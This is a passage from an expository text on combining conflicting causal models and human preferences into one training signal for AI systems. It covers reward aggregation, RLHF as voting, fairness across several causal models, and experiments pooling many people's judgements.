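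These matches show that people notice what is happening around them, or hear about it in the news, but they are only limited evidence that the causal models are right. A fisher can know that the water is warmer and still be mistaken about what warmth does to striped bass. With only three states, a guess would pick the correct one a third of the time for each concern, though three correct answers in a row are less likely to be chance. Nobody checked whether the fishers went out less often after storms, so the predictions about behaviour remain statements of intention. The study compared the states with one another, so it doesn't show whether a pooled map was more accurate than a typical fisher's.

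The three-state study raises a problem for pooling that the other studies don't. In the pike study, the researchers treated differences between groups mainly as biases around a common truth, but the differences between the three states may reflect different conditions. In Massachusetts, 63% of respondents mainly sought striped bass, while in Florida the most popular target, snook, accounted for only 15%, followed closely by several other species. Warmer water could well be bad for the fish sought in Massachusetts and good for those sought in Florida. If so, a single averaged map for the whole coast would be wrong in both states, even though none of the fishers had made a mistake.

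## Turning conflicting specifications into one training signal

A school that trains one tutor on many teachers' models runs the same risk as a researcher who averages fishers' maps from different states. Training the tutor requires one number for each outcome, so whoever combines the models settles every disagreement, including those that nobody has noticed. The right way to settle a disagreement depends on why the teachers disagree.

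### Four reasons for a conflict

Suppose two teachers give different weights to the effect of some kind of practice on retention. There are four likely reasons.

| Reason | Example | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| One of them is mistaken | Ada thinks spacing directly adds 20 points to retention, and Ben thinks it adds 60 | A trial |
| They mean different things | By "repetition", one means the same exercise ten times and the other means ten exercises on one topic | Splitting the factor in two |
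| They describe different circumstances | One teaches beginners and the other teaches advanced pupils | Recording which pupils each model covers |
| They want different things | One cares about tomorrow's exam and the other about next month | A decision about whose aims count |

Averaging people's conflicting estimates works only when they differ because of mistakes, since only then is there a single true value for the errors to cancel around. If doing the same exercise ten times adds 5 points to retention and doing ten different exercises adds 35, the average of 20 is wrong for both kinds of practice.

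Averaging two correct models can produce a wrong one when they describe different circumstances. Suppose Lena teaches beginners and Marek teaches advanced pupils, and each knows exactly how three kinds of practice change their own pupils' chance of retention, in percentage points.

| Practice | Lena's pupils | Marek's pupils | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | +40 | −40 | 0 |
| Problems without help | −40 | +40 | 0 |
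| Problems with hints | +10 | +10 | +10 |

A tutor trained on the average gives everyone hints, so every pupil gains 10 points instead of 40. The averaged predictions for the other two kinds of practice are off by 40 points for every pupil, although neither teacher made a mistake. If half the pupils are beginners and the tutor can't tell which, hints are the best choice, because the average correctly describes the mixed group. Using the average is an error when the tutor could find out a pupil's level.

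A compromise between people's aims may be sensible, but it isn't more accurate than the views it combines. In the true model of the earlier example, repetition without spacing gives a 95% chance of a high quiz score and a 24.5% chance of retention. Adding spacing changes these to 75% and 82.5%. If the quiz and retention count equally, the combined schedule is much better. Repetition alone is better only if the quiz gets more than about 74% of the weight.

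### Two confident sources

A learning system often receives conflicting evidence with no explanation of the conflict. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of someone who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. She may praise toast only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. A system will confidently infer that she prefers toast if it learns only from her words, or cake if it learns only from her choices.

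The standard way to combine independent evidence is to multiply the probabilities, but this works badly if the system has the wrong model of how one source relates to the truth. Suppose a tutor starts with three equally likely guesses about a teacher's aim and has two sources of evidence, what she says and what she praises in class.

| Possible aim | Judging by her words | Judging by her praise | After multiplying and rescaling |
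|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 94.9% | 0.1% | 21.6% |
| Quiz score | 0.1% | 94.9% | 21.6% |
| Neat notes | 5% | 5% | 56.8% |

Neat notes become the most likely aim, although neither source supports them. The calculation assigns almost no probability to a teacher talking about retention while wanting high quiz scores, so an aim that is merely unlikely under both sources ends up with the highest probability.

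When specifications conflict, Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that the system fall back on a broader range of reward functions, each with some probability. Their system acts while it is still learning what people want, so it should earn some reward now, ask useful questions, and avoid steps that would prevent it from pursuing another aim later. They list four properties the range should have.

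The combined specification should include every reward function that takes each weight from one source or the other, because each source may have a few wrong weights, as well as the trade-offs in between. In the paper's example, an assistant can book flights that cost $1, $2, $6 or $9 and take 9, 5, 2 or 1 hours, respectively. One source puts nine times as much weight on each hour as on each dollar, which favours the $9 flight, and the other does the reverse, which favours the $1 flight. If the assistant averaged the weights, it would book the $2 flight without asking. If it also considered the intermediate trade-offs, it would recognise that any of the four flights might be right, and ask.

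The range should also be informative, so that the system keeps any behaviour that both sources lead to. For example, a household robot needn't ask whether to use soap if both sources would have it wash the dishes with soap. Finally, the range should be balanced, so that the behaviours each source recommends are about equally probable, even if one source uses larger numbers.

Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) combines behaviour rather than reward weights. It picks a random proportion, say 30%, and simulates an agent that follows one source's reward function in 30% of its runs and the other's in the rest. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, to find a single reward function that would produce the same mixture. Repeating this with other proportions produces a range of reward functions.

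They prove that following any reward function in MIRD's range achieves, on average, at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two sources. This guarantee is weak if one source is badly wrong. For example, if one source rewards quiz scores, as Ada would, a tutor whose pupils mostly forget the material could still satisfy it.

MIRD is balanced and very informative, but it generally leaves out combinations of individual weights and some intermediate trade-offs. A variant, MIRD-IF, includes both by simulating agents that follow every combination of the sources' weights. However, it is guaranteed to keep a behaviour only if all those combinations lead to it. The common method of adding the two reward functions produces a single function, with no record that the sources disagreed.

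The researchers tested seven methods in a small simulated kitchen. The agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but it can't undo any step. In one test, one source valued cake at 3, the other valued toast at 3, and both valued pasta at 1. If each source may have a few wrong weights, both 3s could be errors and pasta could be the best dish, so the agent should save the flour. Only the methods that allow for such errors saved it. But neither source's reward function would lead an agent to make pasta. An agent that trusts this agreement should make dough, and by that standard the methods that saved the flour failed and the others passed. No method can meet both standards, so the designer has to decide how far to trust what the sources agree on.

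Another test varied the reward for cake while keeping the reward for toast at 1. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to let the toast reward overwhelm the cake reward, although they sometimes led the agent to do nothing when it should have made dough.

The tests covered only two sources in one tiny world and didn't include asking questions. MIRD would also need a lot of computation in a realistic world, because it has to run inverse reinforcement learning separately for every reward function in the range. More fundamentally, the method assumes that a true reward function exists. That makes sense for one person whose words and choices conflict, but if two teachers want different things, the tutor could question them forever without becoming less uncertain.

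### Preference learning as an election

Chatbots commonly learn from many people through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to give each response a score, and the chatbot then learns to produce responses with high scores. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that someone prefers response a to response b at

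e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)),

where u(a) and u(b) are the scores. It has one set of scores for everybody, so it treats all disagreement as noise.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when the disagreement is real, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, which here means the share of people who prefer a response to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly spread comparisons, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

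Suppose 100 teachers compare three plans for the tutor: spread practice over several days, mix some practice today with some later, or cram it all into one evening. Sixty prefer spreading, then mixing, then cramming. The other 40 have students with an exam in three days, so they prefer mixing, then cramming, then spreading.

| Plan | Preferred to spreading | Preferred to mixing | Preferred to cramming | Borda count |
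|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mixing | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Cramming | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Mixing gets the highest fitted score, although 60% of the teachers prefer spreading to either alternative. The scores are about 1.55 for mixing, 1.24 for spreading and 0 for cramming, which implies that only 42% of teachers would prefer spreading to mixing. If the school had never asked about cramming, spreading would have beaten mixing by 60 to 40. So the tutor's aim can depend on which losing options the school asks about.

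Teachers who understand this have a reason to misreport their preferences. If 21 of the 60 pretend to prefer cramming to mixing, the Borda count for mixing falls to 59.5% and spreading wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that RLHF has the same weakness.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot that advises on college admissions, and most of its customers come from high-income families. These customers mostly would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit when they read about the grant and the other 20% gain 20, the average gain is (0.2 × 20) − (0.8 × 1) = 3.2, but 80% of users would still choose the answer that leaves the grant out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm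 can always recover the order of average benefits from such comparisons. Fitting numerical ratings by least squares does recover the averages, though in practice it requires people to use the rating scale in the same way.

The learned ranking generally matches the ranking by average benefit if people's judgements differ from the average only by random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every response. This condition fits teachers who make unrelated mistakes, but not teachers with different pupils or aims.

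To detect other kinds of disagreement, Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model learn a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. They tried this on a dataset in which some people had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful, without telling the model which criterion each judgement used. In one version, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two together. The drop showed that something missing from the data was influencing the judgements.

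They also tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. Another version of their method, which keeps a distribution of scores for each response, did worse than the ordinary model when they used the average score (32.1%), but better when they cautiously judged each response by a very low point in its distribution (13.4%).

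### When a unanimous preference loses

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) distinguish noisy estimates of one truth from legitimate differences in values. For differences in values, they judge a method by whether it treats people's preferences reasonably. If everyone prefers one response to another, the reward model should score the preferred response higher (Pareto optimality). If the majority preferences on all pairs form one ranking that the reward model can represent, the model should produce that ranking (pairwise majority consistency).

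They studied linear reward models, which score each response by a weighted sum of its features. The usual ways of fitting the weights, including Bradley–Terry, can produce a model that fails both conditions. A reward model that can give any score to any response would at least respect unanimous preferences.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how a unanimous preference can lose. In a simplified version of their example, responses have two features, and the only voter scores each response as half the first feature plus the second.

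| Response | First feature | Second feature | Voter's score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | about 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | about −0.01 |

The reward model's weights have a limited total size. Response A differs greatly from the other two, almost entirely in the first feature, so training puts nearly all the weight on that feature. The model then ranks C below B, although the only voter prefers C to B. With several voters, the weights stay small without an imposed limit, because where voters disagree about a pair, a large difference in scores fits one side well but the other badly.

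Hollender and Kraiczy also treat written principles as voters, in which case a response could be less helpful and more toxic than another and still receive a higher reward. They show that the problem can persist with more flexible models, such as polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks. For linear models, they restore agreement with unanimous preferences in an idealised setting where the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly and the two responses in each comparison always differ by the same amount. The reward can still contradict majority preferences in that setting. These are all constructed cases, so they don't show how often real reward models contradict unanimous preferences.

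Ge and colleagues offer a different rule, which satisfies both conditions. It is based on how many alternatives each response beats by majority vote, and it respects unanimous preferences. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, keep the usual kind of training but change the loss function, the formula that penalises wrong predictions. Different loss functions correspond to different voting rules, so a designer who chooses a loss function also chooses, perhaps unknowingly, how to treat minorities and majorities.

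No rule can follow every majority if the majorities form a cycle, as they did among the famine experts. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, for unrestricted preferences, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of people grows. It also cites a more encouraging result, that RLHF respects majority preferences when a single person labels each comparison.

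### The cost in average benefit

A method can break a voting rule and still serve people well on average, so Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss of benefit directly. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average benefit to the average benefit the method delivers. With a distortion of 2, people may get only half the average benefit that was possible.

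They assume that each person's benefit from a response lies between 0 and 1, and that people choose the more beneficial of two responses with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in benefit)).

With β = 5, someone who gains 1 from one response and nothing from another chooses correctly 99.3% of the time.

Suppose the school has many plans to choose from. Plan X gives 20% of pupils a benefit of 1 and the rest nothing. Every other plan gives those 20% nothing and the rest 0.1. Plan X therefore has an average benefit of 0.20, and each of the others has 0.08. But when pupils compare plan X with another plan, it wins almost exactly half the time, because the 20% who benefit from it nearly always choose it, while the rest only slightly prefer the other plan and often choose at random. The other plans tie with one another. If each pupil makes one comparison, the data look like coin tosses, so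 the school has to guess and will probably pick a plan with an average benefit of 0.08, a distortion of 2.5.

Gölz and colleagues prove that when there are many alternatives and each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.53 for β = 5. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat in an average comparison. For RLHF, they can guarantee only the square of that figure, about 6.4, and only if the system is free to choose any response.

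Developers usually keep the trained system close to the original model, and under that constraint RLHF's worst case grows exponentially with β. The reward model fits the most common comparisons best, so it may rank two rarely compared responses in the wrong order. This error does great harm if those two are the only responses the system can realistically choose between.

### Fairness under several causal models

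Sometimes the specification includes a condition, such as counterfactual fairness, that should hold whichever causal model is right. A prediction about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's race, for example, been different and everything race affects had changed accordingly. Whether a predictor meets this condition depends on what race affects, and experts may disagree about that. Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, look for a single predictor that is approximately fair under all the competing models.

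In a simplified example, a law school predicts applicants' results from their college grades and an entrance test. One expert thinks that race changes an applicant's college grades by 10 points and doesn't affect the test. A second thinks it changes the test score by 10 points and doesn't affect the grades. A predictor that uses only the test is fair in the first expert's model, and one that uses only the grades is fair in the second's. Averaging the two predictors puts half the weight on each score, so race changes the prediction by 5 points in both models, and the average is unfair whichever expert is right.

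A predictor that is exactly fair in both models can't use either score, so it has to predict the same result for everyone. Russell and colleagues point out that, as we add causal models, we eventually reach a point where only such constant predictors are fair in all of them. They therefore allow the prediction to change by a small amount, ε. If ε is 2 points, the law school can put a weight of up to 0.2 on each score. In general, training minimises

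prediction error + λ × Σ (over the causal models) max(0, change in prediction − ε),

averaged over people. The change in prediction is how much it would differ if the person's race were different, and λ sets how heavily training penalises unfairness.

They applied the method to more than 20,000 American law students and to people awaiting sentencing in Broward County, Florida, with two causal models for each dataset. They required the predictors to meet the fairness condition for at least 95% of people in both models. The predictors became more accurate as ε increased, and on the Florida data they clearly beat a constant prediction even under strict settings. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that the method still requires a finite list of known candidate models. The guarantee doesn't cover the true model if it isn't on that list.

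Zennaro and Ivanovska instead pool the experts' graphs. In the example from *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation*, two professors, Alice and Bob, model the selection of PhD students. Both think that gender affects an applicant's chance of having had a job, and that the department the applicant came from affects the final mark. Only Alice thinks that gender also affects which department the applicant came from.

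The head of department can first remove everything that gender affects in either model and then pool what remains, which leaves only the cover letter. Or she can pool first, keeping only the edges that both professors drew, and then remove what gender affects. Alice's edge from gender to department is then dropped because only she drew it, so the department, the mark and the letter all remain. If Alice is right, the resulting predictor is unfair. Removing before pooling avoids that, but it lets one mistaken expert rule out useful information.

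*Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (Zennaro and Ivanovska, 2018) adds made-up numbers to the example. Two applicants differ only in gender. Alice's model scores the woman at 4.72 and the man at 2.72, and Bob's scores them at 3.34 and 2.84. Pooling the models first, then averaging over the factors that the pooled model excludes, gives both applicants a score of 3.02 in Alice's model and 2.31 in Bob's. The head of department can average these into a single score of 2.67. Zennaro and Ivanovska caution that averages may not be ideal, because the distributions behind them have several peaks.

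The professors only describe how the factors affect one another, and the head of department decides that gender must not count. If the professors had built their own views of fairness into their graphs, the vote would have mixed their beliefs about cause and effect with their aims.

### Choosing among four responses

Lena's and Marek's models show how differently the main responses to conflict can turn out.

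| Response | Result for Lena's and Marek's pupils | Best suited to | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the models | Everyone gets hints and gains 10 points | Unrelated mistakes about the same thing | The average may be wrong for everyone |
| Satisfy all the models | Everyone gets hints, the only practice that harms nobody | Conditions that must hold whoever is right | Few choices remain as models are added |
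| Keep a distribution | The tutor starts with hints and tests the pupil's level before choosing | Conflicts that further evidence can explain | The tutor may hesitate for too long |
| Keep separate models | Each group gets its best practice and gains 40 points | Known groups with different circumstances or aims | Each group's mistakes survive |

The tutor can use separate models without always knowing which group a pupil belongs to. If it puts a share p of pupils in the right group, the average gain is 40p − 40(1 − p) points. This exceeds the 10 points from hints when p is above 62.5%.

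But if the conflict comes from a mistake, keeping the models apart preserves the mistake. Suppose the school assumes that Ada and Ben disagree because their pupils differ, when all pupils actually learn the same way. Ada's pupils would then get repetition without spacing, and most would forget the material. Before separating the models, the school should run the same trial with both groups of pupils to see whether the effects differ.

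When people want different things, separate policies for each group can do better than any single policy. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a simple example with two equally large groups and two responses, in which one response benefits only the first group and the other benefits only the second. Any policy that treats everyone alike has an average benefit of 1/2, whereas giving each group the response that benefits it raises the average to 1.

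In practice, groups overlap. A pupil may be a beginner, have an exam soon and speak English as a second language. Training a separate model for every combination of K groups could require 2^K models, most with little data. Brodkey and colleagues propose an algorithm that learns one policy per group and gives each person a weighted mixture of their groups' policies. Each comparison a person makes updates the policies of all their groups.

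They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with groups defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. The algorithms received one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08 with group policies, 1.28 with Nash learning for the whole population, and 1.12 when a coffee was chosen at random. Nash learning therefore left the worst-served group worse off than random choice did. The researchers had chosen the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, and they describe the study as exploratory. Group policies would help less if the groups didn't predict what people want.

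Separate policies are impossible when one decision applies to everybody. The tutor can give each pupil different exercises, but the school has only one exam timetable. If some teachers want exams straight after each topic and others want them a month later, somebody has to decide how much weight to give each side's preference.

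## Experiments that train systems on many people's judgements

To find out whether its teachers' causal models are worth pooling, the school would have to build one tutor from the aggregate model and others from individual teachers' models, train them all on the same records, and compare them. In *Learning and Inference in Collective Knowledge Bases*, Richardson (2004) ran an experiment of this kind with printers.

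### Nine people and a printer

Nine computer users, who knew how to print but not the details of how Windows handles printing, each received a list of 76 yes/no factors, such as whether print spooling is enabled. They wrote down the direct causes of each factor, which took two to five hours. Richardson pooled their answers into one Bayesian network and estimated its probabilities from 50, 100 or 500 example cases. The cases came from Microsoft's network for diagnosing printer faults, which has 112 edges and also served as the reference model.

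Richardson and Domingos, in *Learning with Knowledge from Multiple Experts*, had already described the pooling rule. Like the later method of Amirkhani and colleagues, it weighs each answer by how often people miss, reverse and invent edges. Suppose that people report a true edge correctly 50% of the time, reverse it 10% of the time and miss it 40% of the time. Where there is no edge, they invent one in a given direction 2.5% of the time. Before anyone answers, an edge from A to B has a probability of 5%, and so does the reverse. If three of nine people report an edge from A to B and the other six report nothing, the relative weights are

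edge from A to B: 0.05 × 0.5³ × 0.4⁶ = 0.0000256

no edge: 0.9 × 0.025³ × 0.95⁶ = 0.0000103

The edge therefore has a probability of about 71%, although a majority vote would reject it. People often overlook true edges, but three people will rarely invent the same false one if their mistakes are independent. If the pooled graph contains a cycle, the method removes the least probable edges until the cycle is gone.

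Richardson scored each trained network by its Kullback–Leibler (K-L) distance from the true one:

Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x)).

Here x runs over every possible state of the printer, P is the true probability of that state, and Q is its probability according to the trained network. The distance is 0 when P and Q are equal for every state.

When the program kept the graph fixed and used the data only to estimate probabilities, the pooled network came closer to the truth than all but the best of the networks built from individual people's answers. By Richardson's calculation, it also did better than a geometric average of the separate networks' predictions.

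This advantage disappeared when the program could also use the data to revise the graph. The K-L distances were then similar whether it started from the pooled graph, one person's graph or no edges. Even starting from the true graph hardly helped, which Richardson attributes to the simplicity of the problem. But the pooled answers still led to graphs with fewer wrong edges than one person's answers did, and data alone led to the most wrong edges.

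The K-L distance measures only how closely a network's predictions of what someone would observe match those of Microsoft's network, which is treated as the truth. A network with a reversed arrow can match every observed frequency and still lead someone to repair the wrong thing. For a tutor that has to choose what pupils practise, the smaller number of wrong edges may therefore matter more than the equal K-L distances.

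To imitate more knowledgeable contributors, Richardson also had the nine people study the true network, with explanations, and list the causes again. But people who have just seen the answers may make quite different mistakes from specialists who learned the subject over many years, so the second round is weaker evidence about pooling real expertise.

One small experiment on printers can't settle the matter for other fields. Lin and colleagues still list as open questions what benchmarks such systems need and what guarantees are possible when a program combines data with knowledge spread across many people.

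### Rules that join up

In an earlier part of the same project, four volunteers wrote rules about printer faults instead of listing causes. The system combined their 185 rules, used 200 solved cases to learn how much weight to give each rule, and then had to pick the correct cause of each new fault from 23 possibilities. Random guessing would have been right 4.5% of the time.

| Rules used | Correct before training | Correct after training | Average rank of the true cause after training |
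|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer 1 | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7 |
| Volunteer 2 | 2.6% | 4.5% | 8.6 |
| Volunteer 3 | 2.7% | 10.3% | 10.3 |
| Volunteer 4 | 3.9% | 6.3% | 12.0 |
| Average of the four systems' predictions | 2.2% | 17.6% | 6.7 |
| All rules together | 4.6% | 34.6% | 5.7 |

After training, the pooled rules found the true cause more than twice as often as the best volunteer's rules. They also did about twice as well as the average of the four systems' predictions, because a single system can connect one person's rule to another's. If one volunteer knows that a loose cable breaks the connection and another knows that a broken connection stops the printer, neither volunteer's system can trace the fault to the cable, and averaging their predictions doesn't help.

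Before training, the pooled rules did no better than guessing and much worse than the first volunteer's rules. The system could learn which rules were reliable only from past faults whose true causes were known. Richardson's comparison also doesn't include a system trained on the 200 cases without any rules, so we can't tell how much of the 34.6% came from the volunteers' rules.

The gain looks smaller in the last column, where a user who tried the suggested repairs in order would need 5.7 attempts on average with the pooled rules and 6.7 with the first volunteer's. Somebody also had to delete by hand a few rules that formed cycles, often because a volunteer had confused cause and effect.

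### What true knowledge adds to data

The printer experiments varied both the human knowledge and the pooling method at once. Constantinou, Guo and Kitson (2021) tested the knowledge alone in *The impact of prior knowledge on causal structure learning*. They gave true information about six known networks to four programs that learn causal graphs from data. The networks had 8 to 109 factors, and the programs received between 100 and a million simulated records.

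Information about which edges exist, and their direction, improved the learned graphs most. Information about which edges don't exist, or which factors come first, was many times less useful. Part of the reason is that the Alarm network has 46 edges and 620 pairs of factors with no edge between them, so 23 facts cover half of the existing edges but less than 4% of the missing ones.

The result seems to conflict with the advice of Vashishtha and colleagues, who suggest asking people for the order of the factors and learning the edges from data. But this experiment used only correct information. People make far fewer mistakes about order than about direct effects, so it may still be better to ask them about order.

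The results also depended on whether the programs could change the information they were given. With little data, fixing half of the true edges in place worked better than supplying the whole true graph as a starting point, probably because the programs changed correct edges in the starting graph to fit a noisy sample. With plenty of data, the complete starting graph worked better.

When data were scarce, correct information brought the graphs closer to the truth but lowered their scores on a standard measure that rewards a close fit to the data and penalises complexity. A school that tested its teachers' beliefs against a few dozen pupils' records could reject correct beliefs for the same reason.

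The seemingly harmless assumption that every factor must be connected to the rest did reduce accuracy. When the researchers built it into the programs, the programs added whatever edges fitted least badly, and many of these were wrong.

### How many wrong edges are too many

Constantinou and colleagues took all their information from the true graphs, so their results can't show when human knowledge starts to do harm. They acknowledge that error-free knowledge exaggerates the benefit, although their clean simulated data may understate it, because the programs are unusually accurate on such data without help. *Causal Structure Learning Supervised by Large Language Model* (2023) explains that the effect of prior knowledge is hard to work out in theory because it depends on how sparse and noisy the data are.

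A rough calculation still shows what the limit depends on. Suppose that a program must include every edge the teachers supply. Without their help, it would find a share d of the true edges and would add false edges between a share f of the unconnected pairs. Each true edge from the teachers then removes 1 − d mistakes on average, because the program would have found some of them anyway. Each false edge adds 1 − f mistakes. If a share w of the supplied edges is false, the benefit and the harm are equal when

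(1 − w) × (1 − d) = w × (1 − f),

which gives

w = (1 − d) / ((1 − d) + (1 − f)).

| What the program can learn by itself | Share of wrong edges at which help becomes harm |
|---|---|
| Nothing (d = 0, f = 0) | 50% |
| 60% of true edges, with false edges between 5% of unconnected pairs | 30% |
| 90% of true edges, with false edges between 5% of unconnected pairs | 10% |

The school can tolerate fewer wrong edges when its data are better. The online crowd in Berenberg and Bagrow's experiment would exceed all three limits, since about four in five of the edges it accepted in a typical graph would be false. The real limit may also be lower than the one in the table, because the edges people get right are often obvious ones that the program would have found by itself.

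A forced mistake can also cause others. Suppose rain and a sprinkler both make a lawn wet but don't affect each other. If somebody insists that the wet lawn causes the rain, a program with enough data can fit the observed frequencies only by adding a second false edge, between the rain and the sprinkler. Correct edges can help the program get neighbouring edges right.

Wrong edges matter less when the data can weaken them. Richardson also simulated experts who removed or reversed half of the true edges and added about as many false ones, so roughly half of each expert's edges were wrong. He then estimated the probabilities from 100 cases. In four known networks, one expert's graph achieved 47% to 57% of the true graph's improvement in K-L distance over an empty graph. Ten experts together achieved 93% to 98%.

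Even when the estimated effect of a false edge is close to zero, including the edge leaves less data for each estimate. A factor with four yes/no causes has 16 possible combinations of causes, so a sample of 100 provides about six cases per combination on average. Adding two needless causes raises the number of combinations to 64 and leaves fewer than two cases for each. Richardson reduced this problem by blending each estimate with others that ignored some of the causes.

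The result for ten experts depends on their mistakes being independent, which the simulation guaranteed. If seven of the ten had shared a mistake, as the Adas do, the pooling rule would have treated it as almost certainly true. In tests on simulated and real data, Amirkhani and colleagues also found that experts' opinions can improve the learned graph if the method takes each expert's accuracy into account.

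### Playing better than one's teachers

The school could skip causal models and train the tutor to imitate what teachers do. The tutor might still become better than the best teacher. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed with chess that a system trained by imitation can sometimes outperform the best player it imitates.

Researchers trained three neural networks to predict the next move in chess games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or the players' ratings. The first network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. When the networks nearly always played the move to which they assigned the highest probability, the first two reached a rating of around 1500, higher than any player in their training data. The third did not outperform the players it was trained on.

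Picking the most likely move amounts to holding a vote. Imagine three players and positions with four possible moves. Each player knows the best move in a different third of the positions and chooses at random in the rest, so each finds it

1/3 × 100% + 2/3 × 25% = 50%

of the time. A network that imitates all three perfectly gives each move the average of the probabilities with which they would play it. In every position, one player knows the best move and two are guessing, so the best move gets

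(100% + 25% + 25%) / 3 = 50%,

and each of the other three gets about 17%. If the network chooses moves with these probabilities, it is right half the time, just like the players. If it always chooses the most likely move, it is right every time, because the guesses are spread over all four moves and the one player's knowledge tips the balance.

A setting called the temperature, T, controls how far the network favours likely moves. In its usual form, it changes each probability p to

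p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T),

where the sum covers all the possible moves. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of the best move from 50% to 75%, and a temperature close to 0 raises it to nearly 100%. Zhang and colleagues prove that at a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator can't outperform the best of the people it imitates, if each of them contributes equally to every kind of position.

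The same vote makes results worse when most people share a mistake. Suppose the tutor imitates the 100 teachers in choosing between repetition and spacing. The 70 Adas choose repetition, which 24.5% of pupils remember the material after. The 20 Bens and 10 Coras choose spacing, after which 75.5% do. At a temperature of 1, the tutor chooses repetition 70% of the time, and 39.8% of pupils remember the material. At a temperature near 0, it always chooses repetition, and 24.5% remember it.

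In chess, the low temperature helped most at a few critical moments. Zhang and colleagues examined 100 games by the network trained on the weakest players. Lowering the temperature from 1 to near 0 raised the network's chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The network also chose a strong chess program's top-ranked move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Weak players tend to play reasonably until they blunder, and if they blunder in different ways, the vote removes many of these mistakes.

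The researchers think the third network failed to outperform the players it learned from because those players' mistakes were less varied. In common positions, players rated up to 1500 did make less varied moves than the weaker groups. With only three networks, though, other explanations are possible. The first two both reached about 1500, which may have been the highest rating a network of this size could reach by reading games.

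They also ran a simpler test in which they could control how much the labellers disagreed. Five simulated labellers sorted examples into ten categories, each using a version of the correct rule with random errors added. A model trained on 10,000 examples, each labelled by one randomly chosen labeller, was more accurate than the best labeller when the labellers differed a lot and the temperature was low.

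Chess results are a good test of whether judgements are right, because the moves either win games or don't. But these experiments pool people's choices, not their causal models, and the network never learns why a player made a move. The training also removes only errors that vary from person to person. Zhang and colleagues stress that they found no evidence of solutions that a human expert couldn't have devised. If none of the teachers had ever used spacing, a tutor that imitated them couldn't discover it.

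### Combining labels before training or during it

In the test with five labellers, each example had just one label, so there was no vote before training. The model combined the labellers' judgements by learning from many similar examples. The school can likewise train the tutor on every teacher's answer and let it learn the most common one, or it can settle each question by majority vote first and train the tutor on the winning answers.

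Suppose 60 of 100 teachers recommend spacing for a certain kind of pupil and 40 recommend repetition. A tutoring system trained on the majority's answer learns to recommend spacing with complete confidence. One trained on all the answers learns probabilities of 60% and 40%. It also recommends spacing if it picks the more likely option, but its probabilities reflect the teachers' disagreement, which could prompt it to run a test or ask a question.

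Voting first also requires more answers per question. If each teacher is right 70% of the time and errs independently, 10,000 answers can provide either 10,000 labels that are 70% accurate or, with five teachers per question, 2,000 labels that are 84% accurate. The smaller set contains fewer mistakes but covers fewer situations, and any mistakes the teachers share remain in both sets.

Training on individual people's labels may not help much on ordinary labelling tasks, where Wullschleger and colleagues found only modest gains. It matters more when people disagree about aims. If the records don't show who gave which answer, a tutor can't tell whether 40 answers came from a group of 40 teachers with different aims or were scattered mistakes.

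### A constitution written by a thousand people

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) turned many people's statements into a written specification for a chatbot. They used Constitutional AI, in which a language model compares possible responses according to a list of written principles, called the constitution, and the chatbot is trained on those comparisons. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can read and debate such a list more easily than thousands of individual ratings.

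The participants were 1,002 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region, but they had to have some familiarity with generative AI. They proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable proposals, leaving 275 statements.

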